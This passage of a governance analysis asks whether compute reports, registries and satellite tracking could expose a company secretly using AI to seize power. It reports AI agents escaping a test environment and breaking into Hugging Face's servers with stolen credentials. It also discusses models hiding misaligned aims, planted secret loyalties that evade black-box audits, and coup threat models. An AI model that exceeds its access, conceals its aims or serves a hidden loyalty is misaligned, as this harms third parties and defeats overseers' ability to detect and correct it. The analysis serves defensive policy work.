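Whether compute figures would reveal a bid for power depends largely on the share of its chips a firm would need. Setting aside 5% of OpenAI's estimated fleet would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in research. If AI matched human experts while using no more computation than a brain, the range calculated earlier for the whole fleet implies that this 5% could run between 700 and 7 million copies. With 700 copies, the project would be about the size of a small company. The firm might then need far more chips, and customers and staff would probably notice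 losing them. With 7 million, the firm could have a vast workforce and its accounts would barely change. Better measurements of how much compute an AI system needs to do expert work would therefore help settle whether compute figures would miss such a project.

Researchers could also test the value of compute figures on past models. For models whose period of internal use is now known, such as GPT-4, they could check whether records of chips, power and compute allocation from those months would have revealed the model. The case for visibility would be stronger if the records showed a clear change before employees or the company said anything, and weaker if those months looked like any others.

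The most direct evidence would come from a real case of an executive misusing an internal model. Investigators could compare the compute used with the firm's normal monthly variation to see whether regular reporting could have caught the project. If it did not stand out, the case would show that even honest and complete capacity figures can miss such misuse.

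## The case that being seen would not stop owners of obedient AI

Suppose the chip records work as well as their supporters hope, and a regulator learns that a chief executive has reserved several thousand chips for a project no colleague may see. The executive would be restrained only if someone had a reason to object and enough influence for the objection to matter. Successful alignment would remove many of the reasons to object, and as AI replaced the company's staff, fewer people would be left to do so.

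*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a fair standard for judging this argument. Because concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, including when the technology does what its operators intend.

### The same data center in two worlds

A company could declare every chip and run its newest model on AI research around the clock. Its registry entry would be the same whether alignment had turned out to be hard or easy, but the people around the model would have very different things to react to.

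If alignment is hard, the model sometimes does things nobody asked for. Staff usually see this first, which gives them something specific to complain about, and some of it also reaches outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

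Members of Congress also reacted. In a letter released by Representative Casar's office, they complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days, and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal safeguards. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had then deployed Astra, a model it acknowledged would be harder to monitor. The agents' conduct was enough to prompt both letters, without proof that anyone at OpenAI meant harm.

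Tom Davidson, the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Filan in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. A company founder planning a power grab would have the same reason to hesitate, since an AI with its own aims would be unreliable.

If alignment is easy, testers find nothing wrong with the model. Engineers get good work from it and have no log of odd behaviour to show anyone. No agent breaks into another company unless somebody orders it to, so there is no break-in for an evaluator to investigate or a senator to write a letter about. The owner can also trust the AI to keep a secret, and the outcome then depends almost entirely on what the owner wants.

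This comparison slightly overstates the protection in the hard world, because that protection depends on people seeing evidence of misalignment, and a misaligned AI may hide it. As an invented example, if a model had a 10% chance each month of causing an incident that outsiders noticed, they would have about a 72% chance of at least one warning within a year. If it concealed its aims well and the monthly chance was 1%, the figure would fall to about 11%. Davidson thinks a leader who wrongly believed his AI was aligned could go ahead with a coup and later lose power to the AI.

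Filan suggested another source of restraint: an executive who managed to train a secret loyalty into a model would have learned that the model could fool people, and ought to worry that it was fooling him. Davidson was only partly persuaded, because the company could coach the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, more sophisticated tests out of the training, and so might still have good evidence that the model was loyal. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread his AI through the armed forces faster than his rivals spread theirs, and that real fear of misalignment would slow him down. That fear would restrain only owners who feel it, and Davidson starts from the assumption that companies are not very worried, so competition will lead them to deploy widely.

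Easy alignment also helps regulators, who could have their own obedient models read millions of pages of logs and training records, which no human team could do. This works only if the regulators' models are about as good as the company's. Davidson and colleagues worry that they won't be, because the leading company may keep its best model to itself, leaving auditors to catch a system more capable than their tools.

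### Workers who cannot refuse

In 1973, President Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the president. Davidson and colleagues cite this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, along with soldiers who refuse to join coups and employees who expose their companies.

An engineer at an AI company who refuses an order may delay the work. If they resign, they take knowledge with them, and colleagues will ask why they left. If they report the order to a regulator, they can bring in people with legal powers. An obedient AI does none of these things unless somebody has trained it to, and an executive who wants a private project has no reason to ask for that training.

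The check can weaken even if the company fires no one. Davidson and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that companies automate, because doing so speeds up their progress and executives face few obstacles. As AI takes over writing the training code and choosing the data, the people who remain see less of how the company makes each model. They may still be willing to speak up, but they no longer know what there is to report. In the illustrative figures used earlier, a group of five was far more likely than a group of 50 to keep a plot secret.

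AI companies still need their staff, and the staff can act together. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies argued that industry and government may need the option to buy time if AI progress outpaces anyone's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories have bargaining power largely because their employers cannot yet do without them.

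Davidson told Filan that employees should decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. He also said they should insist on positive evidence that nobody could give a model a secret loyalty, rather than wait for signs that somebody had. He was more nervous about employees secretly altering a training run to prevent such a loyalty, because that closely resembles what they would be trying to stop.

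### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how staff can share information with outsiders and how a company can contest it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The three had already published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that he had been told the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had been given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

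OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to ABC News, it also said that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no more specific reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal memo as well as the public statement, so the company was also defending the dismissals to its remaining staff.

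OpenAI's position is plausible on its face. Details of how agents broke into another company could help someone repeat the attack, and a company that cannot rely on its staff to follow disclosure rules may show evaluators less. But "sensitive information" can cover nearly everything an evaluator needs, and the company decides what the phrase means. The public accounts omit the facts needed to settle the dispute, most importantly what the researchers passed on and whether they had permission. Neither side suggests that anyone was planning to seize power.

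The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. If they are right, the effect could be large even if few people lose their jobs. Suppose fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of exposing a plot from the 5% assumed earlier to 2%. A group of 50 would then keep its secret about 36% of the time instead of 8%. Laws that protect whistleblowers make exposure more likely, provided an employee still knows enough to use them.

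The case also shows that the channel is hard to shut down. OpenAI could dismiss the three researchers, but it could not stop them from publishing a letter, and national news organisations covered both sides within a day. A company that retrains an AI worker for giving an awkward answer faces no such public challenge. The dispute also depended on a malfunction in OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had called in METR because the agents broke into another company's servers, and it would have had no such reason if they had done only what it wanted.

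### Obedient to whom?

So far "aligned" has meant aligned to whoever owns the AI. Developers could instead train a system to put the law first, or to follow a published model specification, which sets out how the system should behave. Such a system might refuse an order, as the person it replaced might have, so the check would remain.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit the people they work for. It builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. A human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, so a bookkeeper whose employer orders her to falsify the accounts cannot simply blame the order. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes much the same rule, that AI should be trained to be loyal to the person it serves except where that would break the law.

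This rule would block several steps in a private power grab. A law-following system would not hack the military's drones or draft a false compute report. Reporting laws would have an extra use, because the AI should refuse an order to hide a training run that the law requires the company to disclose. Without that requirement, the AI would have no legal objection to keeping the run secret.

Some parts of a plot may be legal, however. Davidson and colleagues point out that inserting a secret loyalty might break no law, so they want a separate ban on it. An AI might also exploit gaps in the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to make the maximum legal profit would find tricks that humans could not understand and would never notice. An AI may also lack the background knowledge to recognise an illegal order, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems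 to be easier to fool than people because whoever runs them can feed them false accounts of recent events.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI systems might obey the law too well. The United States began with an illegal break with Britain, and an army and civil service that never broke the law could make a bad government permanent. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. He tentatively suggested that an AI facing a constitutional crisis should act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith, though someone would still have to define good faith.

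A published specification lets outsiders compare a model's conduct with what its developer promised, but it protects them less against the developer itself. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a specification with a "chain of command", in which the model obeys the deploying platform first, then developers, then users. When the company is itself the platform, such a specification puts its leaders at the top unless it also contains limits they cannot override. The company can also rewrite the specification, or use an internal version of the model trained to ignore it. For AI used in research or by the military, Davidson and colleagues therefore want several outside bodies to see the full specification and the public to see a redacted one, together with evidence of how well the models follow it.

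An AI aligned only to its owner provides none of the check that human staff do. An AI aligned to the law or to a well-drafted specification provides part of it, but that part is narrower than a conscience because it covers only what someone wrote down.

### What other safeguards add to a compute report

Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell outsiders who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much compute. But they treat this as one of a larger set of measures, and the others address parts of a plot that a compute report does not. In the earlier example, an executive quietly takes 5% of a declared fleet and runs an existing model on his own project.

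**Rules for legitimate use** would change how the model responds to a chief executive's request. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty, and that private firms not pursue powerful AI weapons research without substantial government oversight. Refusals would miss a plan split into innocent-looking requests over many sessions, such as a hundred separate requests for help with lobbying. They therefore also want companies to log internal use and review it afterwards, alongside the user's role and duties. The logs could show, for example, that the chief executive spent three months asking about the private lives of senators, which a compute report would not record.

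They also suggest that developers could configure AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup, which would partly replace the lost human insiders. This fits easily with alignment, since an AI that reliably does what its training intends would send the alert if trained to. But the executive has an interest in making sure nobody trains it that way.

**Audits for secret loyalties** examine the model itself. Knowing the total training compute doesn't help, because training a model with a different allegiance takes about the same amount. Questioning the model doesn't help much either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave models of three sizes a hidden loyalty, then tried to detect it with a range of "black-box" techniques, which examine only a model's answers. They tested five levels of auditor knowledge and access. Auditors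 did better when they knew whom the model served, but detection remained low. Searching the training data for planted examples worked reliably.

Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Auditors therefore need the data, and ideally the training code and its revision history, but these belong to the company and a plotter might delete them. Davidson suggested to Filan that companies could deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place, with a digital fingerprint to confirm that it matched the version in use. Auditors could then retest the copy years later with better methods, so an executive who planted a hidden loyalty in the model would risk later discovery.

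**Security that binds executives** limits who can reach an unrestricted model or alter one in training. Ordinary security assumes the threat comes from outsiders or junior staff. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about hidden tampering with AI systems, warns that senior leaders can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. It cites the frauds at the blood-testing company Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of power without accountability. Insiders helped expose Theranos, and outside researchers helped catch Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road. Automation would weaken the first kind of check, and internal deployment would weaken the second.

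Davidson and colleagues suggest that access to a model without safeguards should need several people's permission, or go only through a system that records every use. Better still, the company would not train such models except for particular tests, and would delete them afterwards. Different teams would write the specification, turn it into training data and run the training, so that no team could plant a loyalty alone. More than one person would review each piece of training code. They also want a team of testers to try to reach an unrestricted model and to insert a loyalty unnoticed. A firm's compute report could be the same with or without these controls.

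**Shared access to capabilities** gives other people the means to respond. A regulator who learns that a company has an extraordinary planning system is still at a disadvantage if only the company can use it. Davidson and colleagues want strategy tools to go to the public or, where that is too dangerous, to employees, auditors and representatives of all the main political parties. They would give hacking tools first to defenders of critical systems, and would restrict access to military capabilities while having several government bodies oversee them. This conflicts with the usual safety instinct to limit a dangerous model to as few users as possible. They accept that wide release could help terrorists or hostile states, but insist that one person should never be the only user.

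The company's leaders would run these safeguards, as they would the plan in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They reply that some are hard for a leader to remove alone. For instance, a government that buys AI cannot change the terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would lose out if transparency or shared decision-making ended, so they could resist. A leader would also have no respectable excuse for scrapping safeguards that barely reduce productivity. This favours putting safeguards in place early, while a leader who might later want them gone still has no reason to resist.

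### Would knowledge deter the owner anyway?

Davidson and colleagues think many people would be opportunists, though the case against visibility can make it sound as if an owner either wants to seize power or doesn't. In one of their examples, a leader considers a coup only after an unrestricted, superhuman model tells him that seizing power is the best way to achieve his goals and gives him a plan he could plausibly deny. Without private use of that model, he might never have had the idea. Davidson guessed that there was about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a head of state or a company, and called the figure "very made up". One reason he did not go higher was that company leaders might see planting a secret loyalty as a step too far.

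If most potential plotters are opportunists, even modest obstacles are valuable. Compute reporting is one such obstacle, but only if it covers how the chips are used. An executive who must explain where 5% of the firm's chips went has to start lying earlier than one whom nobody asks. A report that gives only the firm's total compute does not force that explanation.

Rivals are another restraint, because if several companies have similar models, none has exclusive access to the best capabilities. Davidson told Filan that two separately trained systems could audit each other for hidden loyalties. The military could let one company's AI operate a robot and another's shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both. He thought two competing companies would provide much of the benefit. Compute figures would help by showing whether one company was buying most of the new chips and leaving its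 competitors behind.

A compute registry would not show a lead that came from better software. Davidson and colleagues cite his estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much progress as three recent years did. If that happened, a company four months ahead of an equally well-equipped rival would have an enormous advantage, but the registry would list the two as equals. Rivalry between companies therefore protects the public better when progress is slow.

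Exposure could also deprive the firm of things it still needs. Until it controls an army or an industrial base of its own, a company depends on customers for money, suppliers for chips and the government for permission to operate. The secret-loyalty route is especially fragile. Davidson noted that the plot would fail if someone found a hidden loyalty in a stored copy of the weights five years after training. He also said the company would have to build that loyalty into hundreds of specialised military systems, watched by contractors and security officials who already worry about foreign tampering. A credible warning before the armed forces bought the software could end the plan, if officials could act on it in time.

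A warning might also help during the attempt. Davidson described to Filan the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups, in which the plotters' main task is to convince everyone in uniform that they have already won. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if nobody contradicts it. Davidson and colleagues note that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If officers already knew that a company had been preparing to take power, they would find it harder to believe its claim to have everyone's support. This only helps while humans still decide what the army does, because autonomous weapons loyal to the company would follow its orders whatever officers believed.

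Companies can also dispute accusations in public. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and warns that they may use their own systems to sway public opinion. It cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. A warning based on chip numbers would be easy to dispute, because the company could truthfully say it needed the chips for research. Logs of what the executive asked the model to do would be much harder to dispute.

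Public warnings are least effective when no one can point to anything the company has done wrong. Davidson and colleagues mention, but leave out of their analysis, a company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI that keeps growing faster than the rest of the economy. It could eventually buy control of most of a country's resources and effectively become the government, without violence and perhaps without breaking any law. The registry would record every new site, and a law-following AI would have no grounds to refuse. To stop such a company, a government would have to decide that a lawful business had become too powerful, and do so while the company still needed its permission for something.

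## Can a large computing site be hidden?

A firm could not hide a site on the scale that leading AI companies now build. Outsiders find such sites in satellite images and estimate their capacity without the owner's help. A site just large enough to train a model with 10^26 operations in three months is much less conspicuous. Its chip supplier, electricity company and local authority would know about it, but to each of them it would look like an ordinary mid-sized data center.

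### How big the site would have to be

At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs

10^26 ÷ (8×10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 16,000 H100s.

Including its share of server and network power, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run needs roughly 23 megawatts. The 20,000-chip Amazon cluster mentioned earlier draws more than 25 megawatts, or a little over 1.25 kilowatts a chip, which is close to this estimate. Cooling requires additional power. Epoch AI assumes in its *Methodology* that a site's peak draw is 1.2 to 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment (its "IT power"), so the grid would have to supply 27 to 32 megawatts.

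Newer chips reduce the power needed. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, has 824 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of about 1.02 million H100s, or 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. With that hardware, the same run needs about 13 megawatts. Denain and Wu's more cautious assumptions about utilisation would require two to five times as many chips, which means 26 to 65 megawatts at Abilene's efficiency and 45 to 113 megawatts with H100s.

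Even the top of that range is small compared with the largest sites on Epoch AI's list in late 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has the most IT power, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s, and could in theory finish the 90-day run in about 31 hours.

The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI finds. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The two rates together imply that the leading sites get roughly 40% more computing capacity out of each megawatt every year. The giants are therefore getting easier to see, while a run of fixed size fits into a smaller building each year. (Whether 10^26 operations still mark a dangerous model is a separate question.)

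### Who sees it being built

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting undeclared data centers or training runs by how much access the observer needs. The paper is about rival states, which cannot freely enter each other's sites but can use satellite pictures, energy monitoring and financial records without the owner's permission. A government watching a company on its own soil has the same sources and can also order suppliers to hand over their files.

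The chipmaker knows who bought the chips, but outsiders mostly see totals. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page gives an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. An order equivalent to 16,000 H100s would be less than 1% of that total, so an analyst working from sales figures could not pick it out.

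The electricity company also learns about a site early, because a large connection takes planning. Some operators begin with their own gas turbines, but Epoch AI expects almost every site to join the grid at some point, which requires a substation nearby. Utilities increasingly want to know who these customers are. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special rates for very large users and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. A customer that has to prove its project is real gives the utility more information about it.

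Data centers normally need an air-quality permit from local authorities for their diesel backup generators. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the site's address, owner and blueprints. Many authorities put these applications online, where anyone can search them. However, nondisclosure agreements may prevent some officials from sharing what they know. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes a bill that would make companies reveal whether a site's owners had signed such agreements with public officials.

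The cooling equipment at a large computing site is visible in satellite images. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment usually sits outside the building or on its roof. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) notes that "it's hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep the hardware from overheating. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of capacity, so observers have many chances to look.

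Lenders and investors see the money spent on large sites. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which few companies can pay without outside funding. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would give outside financiers more reason to ask what they are funding. At the same rate per gigawatt, a 23-megawatt site costs less than $900 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of its size could pay for the smaller site without a special loan.

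These witnesses work for other organisations, so they would remain even if the developer replaced its own staff with obedient AI. This protection could weaken if suppliers also handed their record-keeping to AI systems, particularly ones built by the same developer.

### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI's database is the closest thing to a public register of the world's AI compute. Its analysts learn of a site from news reports, company announcements, older databases or satellite images, then try to locate it. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Together, cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center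 from a warehouse or factory.

The analysts next convert the cooling equipment into computing capacity. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, they built a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its number of fans. From there the calculation runs:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other equipment

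Analysts allow for a cooling overhead because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Unless the company has named its chips, they infer the type from estimates of what the owner was buying at the time. They then express the total in H100-equivalents.

Analysts can sometimes check a model's estimate of a site's cooling capacity against a permit. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, and the model put the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to about 212 megawatts at the industry's usual conversion of three gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton.

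Most estimates are rougher than this. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimates with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had tuned it partly on the same reference figures. Further analysis suggests that 80% of the time an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two. Misreading an image can cause a much bigger error. The analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

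If the estimate for New Carlisle could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true figure lies between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts. The example run's 23 megawatts is about a thirtieth of the width of that range. Satellite pictures can therefore show that a giant site exists and roughly how big it is, but not that its owner has installed 16,000 more chips than it declared.

By 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The analysts look for the biggest sites first and acknowledge that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Buyers worldwide had acquired the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and have bought many more since. Even if the database covered 79% of those 20 million, the remaining 4.2 million could support about 260 runs like the example at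 the same time. These chips may not be deliberately hidden, because the database also omits ordinary data centers that analysts haven't listed yet.

Private firms also track data centers. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a model that the research firm SemiAnalysis built and sells to companies for purposes such as forecasting and monitoring construction. A government could buy such data too. But neither source reliably identifies who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Developers often rent from cloud companies on secret terms, so an observer may know a building's size to within 40% and still have to guess who is using it.

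### How much the leading labs hold

Estimates of a company's total compute are less precise than measurements of individual buildings, but they matter more for a power grab because a company attempting one would use all the compute it controls. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together used about 20% to 30%. The five best-equipped developers, which also include the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half.

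The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed its total power capacity, and its spending can be used to check the result. Press reports put its 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion. Its fleet grew that year from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet averaged a little over a million, the bill comes to roughly $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is close to the $2 an hour implied by Heim and Koessler's $70 million rental price for a 10^26-operation training run.

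The other companies are harder to assess. Part of the evidence on Anthropic is an internal OpenAI memo that guessed at its rival's capacity. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they also use it for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI does not know how much is left for their frontier labs. These estimates depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and a company with something to hide could disclose less.

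More than half of the world's AI compute therefore belongs to or serves others besides the five leaders, and much of it is for rent. An observer who watched only the leaders' known sites would miss whatever they rented elsewhere. The share outside the leaders may shrink. If two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. Hiding a project in someone else's data center would then be harder, but a handful of executives would openly control most of the world's AI compute.

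### What official registries record

A government can demand the figures from operators instead of estimating them from satellite pictures. Several governments now do this or plan to, but their registries are designed for planning electricity supplies and saving energy.

The European Union's rules cover the smallest sites. Operators must report to a European database once a data center's computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The example site is more than 40 times that size. Operators must report the site's name, location, type, and owner or operator, according to *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, by the law firm CMS. They must also report energy and water use and the reuse of waste heat. The European Commission wants these figures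 for planning and for judging how sustainable data centers are, and they don't include a count of AI chips.

Few people can read an individual site's entry in the EU database. The trade association EUDCA points out that a directive requires member states to make operators publish facts such as the owner, operator and municipality, but the regulation behind the database treats each site's report as confidential, so what the public sees depends on the country. Charis Papaevangelou asked the Commission for the data under rules on access to environmental information, then narrowed the request to anonymised figures for each facility after the Commission raised commercial confidentiality. A proposed EU rating scheme would show some facts about each site on a label and keep the rest secret, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The Commission would review the scheme by March 2029 and might then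 add measures of how the computing equipment performs, which would bring the scheme slightly closer to describing the chips.

The United States started later. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, began pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The topics included electricity use, site characteristics and "server metrics", according to EIA (2026). Its administrator told senators in a letter that the pilots also covered power generated on site and were a step towards a mandatory national survey. The pilots were voluntary and covered as few as one site per company, as Senator Warren's office (2026) complained.

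On 27 November the agency proposed the national version, Form EIA-872, for every data center with at least one megawatt of IT capacity. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 replies a year, beginning in 2027. The agency's notice does not list the questions or settle whether answering will be compulsory. The agency would publish only aggregate results, under a statistics law that also bars it from using individual answers for regulation or law enforcement. An investigator who suspected a company of preparing a coup therefore could not get that company's answers from the agency.

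Other American measures use a much higher threshold. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a plan by PJM, which runs the electricity grid across 13 states, to register large users so that it can cut their power during shortages. The federal energy regulator has since approved a rule that makes utilities report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load registry, including in PJM's area, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) by the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. The same article reports that on 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which requires the EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular reporting forms. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) discusses the law's less noticed data-center provisions.

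The Data Center Oversight Act, the bill Edwards describes, would do the most for the public. It would require operators to disclose who owns each site and how much power and water it uses, and the EIA would publish the information. Companies that gave misleading answers could be fined up to $1 million a day. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the bill in late October 2026, and it has not become law.

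| Registry | Status, December 2026 | Smallest site covered | Who can read one site's entry | Records AI chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-center database | In force | 500 kW of IT power | Officials; the public sees some facts in some countries | No |
| US survey, Form EIA-872 | Proposed for 2027 | 1 MW of IT power | EIA statisticians | Unknown, as the questions are unpublished |
| US large-load registry | Approved | 50 MW of demand | Utilities and grid operators | No, only power demand |
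| Data Center Oversight Act | Bill | Not yet law | Anyone | No, only ownership, power and water |

The two registries with thresholds low enough to catch the example site keep their entries mostly confidential, and the grid operators' list would leave it out. The list's 50-megawatt threshold is sensible for preventing blackouts but high for tracking AI. With Abilene's hardware, and about a quarter of the power going to cooling and other overheads, a 50-megawatt site could hold nearly 48,000 H100-equivalents. On the simple conversion, that is enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

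A bigger project would be more likely to appear on the grid list. If a company with OpenAI's estimated fleet moved 5% of it, the share in the earlier example, into a separate building, the site would need at least 70 megawatts, including cooling, even with efficient chips, and the utility would have to report it.

None of these registries separates training from inference. The advocacy group ARI, in *Information is Power* (2026), wants Congress to require that split, along with separate figures for cooling and computing equipment. A regulator might be able to check the answers with a power meter. In large training runs, the chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested on simulated data whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect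 the pulse. When the operator did not disguise it, their method caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it caught at least 87% of runs over a day.

The simulation result still has to be tested at a real data center. Even if it holds up there, somebody has to know about a site before fitting a meter to it. The method also detects only training, so it would miss a private project that ran an existing model.

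### When the chips belong to someone else

When a developer rents compute, the owner knows how much it is renting, and that owner may be a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. xAI may not know what Anthropic does with the chips, but it knows how many there are and would have a commercial interest in noticing anything odd. Google and Meta have no such observer because they own most of the compute they use.

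Heim and colleagues propose making cloud companies keep records and verify customers' reports. This depends on whether the companies can recognise a large training run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that they probably can, even when a customer divides or disguises the work to stay below a reporting threshold. The companies already know what hardware each customer has reserved and for how long, and they measure network traffic and energy use to keep the equipment running. They do not see customers' code or data, but Seferis and Fist think they can recognise large training runs without that access.

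Their conclusion assumes that fewer than ten providers will be able to host a frontier run, and that each will identify its customers and report large jobs to the others or to a central body. They aim to slow a secret run rather than make it impossible, stretching it from the usual hundred days or so to three years or more, by which time the rest of the field should have moved on. This helps against an outsider trying to catch up in secret, but less against a leading company, which can rent a great deal of compute openly and has no need to divide up its work.

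Using compute visibility as a check assumes reporting that mostly does not exist. American cloud access remained largely unregulated in May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government extend its export controls to remote use of chips, and providers might then have to check that their customers were not restricted. But the bill is part of a debate about Chinese companies' access to American hardware, and a provider could comply fully without reporting anything about an American developer.

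Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats this as a way for Europe to train frontier models by linking data centers in different countries. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that it weakens any rule that depends on finding one big building, because each site may be too small to trigger registration and monitoring.

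Counting chips by owner or tenant would be harder to evade than counting buildings. Spreading a run over ten sites does not reduce the operations it needs, so the chips still appear in sales ledgers or rental contracts. An observer who could add up those records for each company would not need to find the sites first. As of late 2026, no registry in Europe or the United States collects these records.

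## Does training compute reveal decisive capability?

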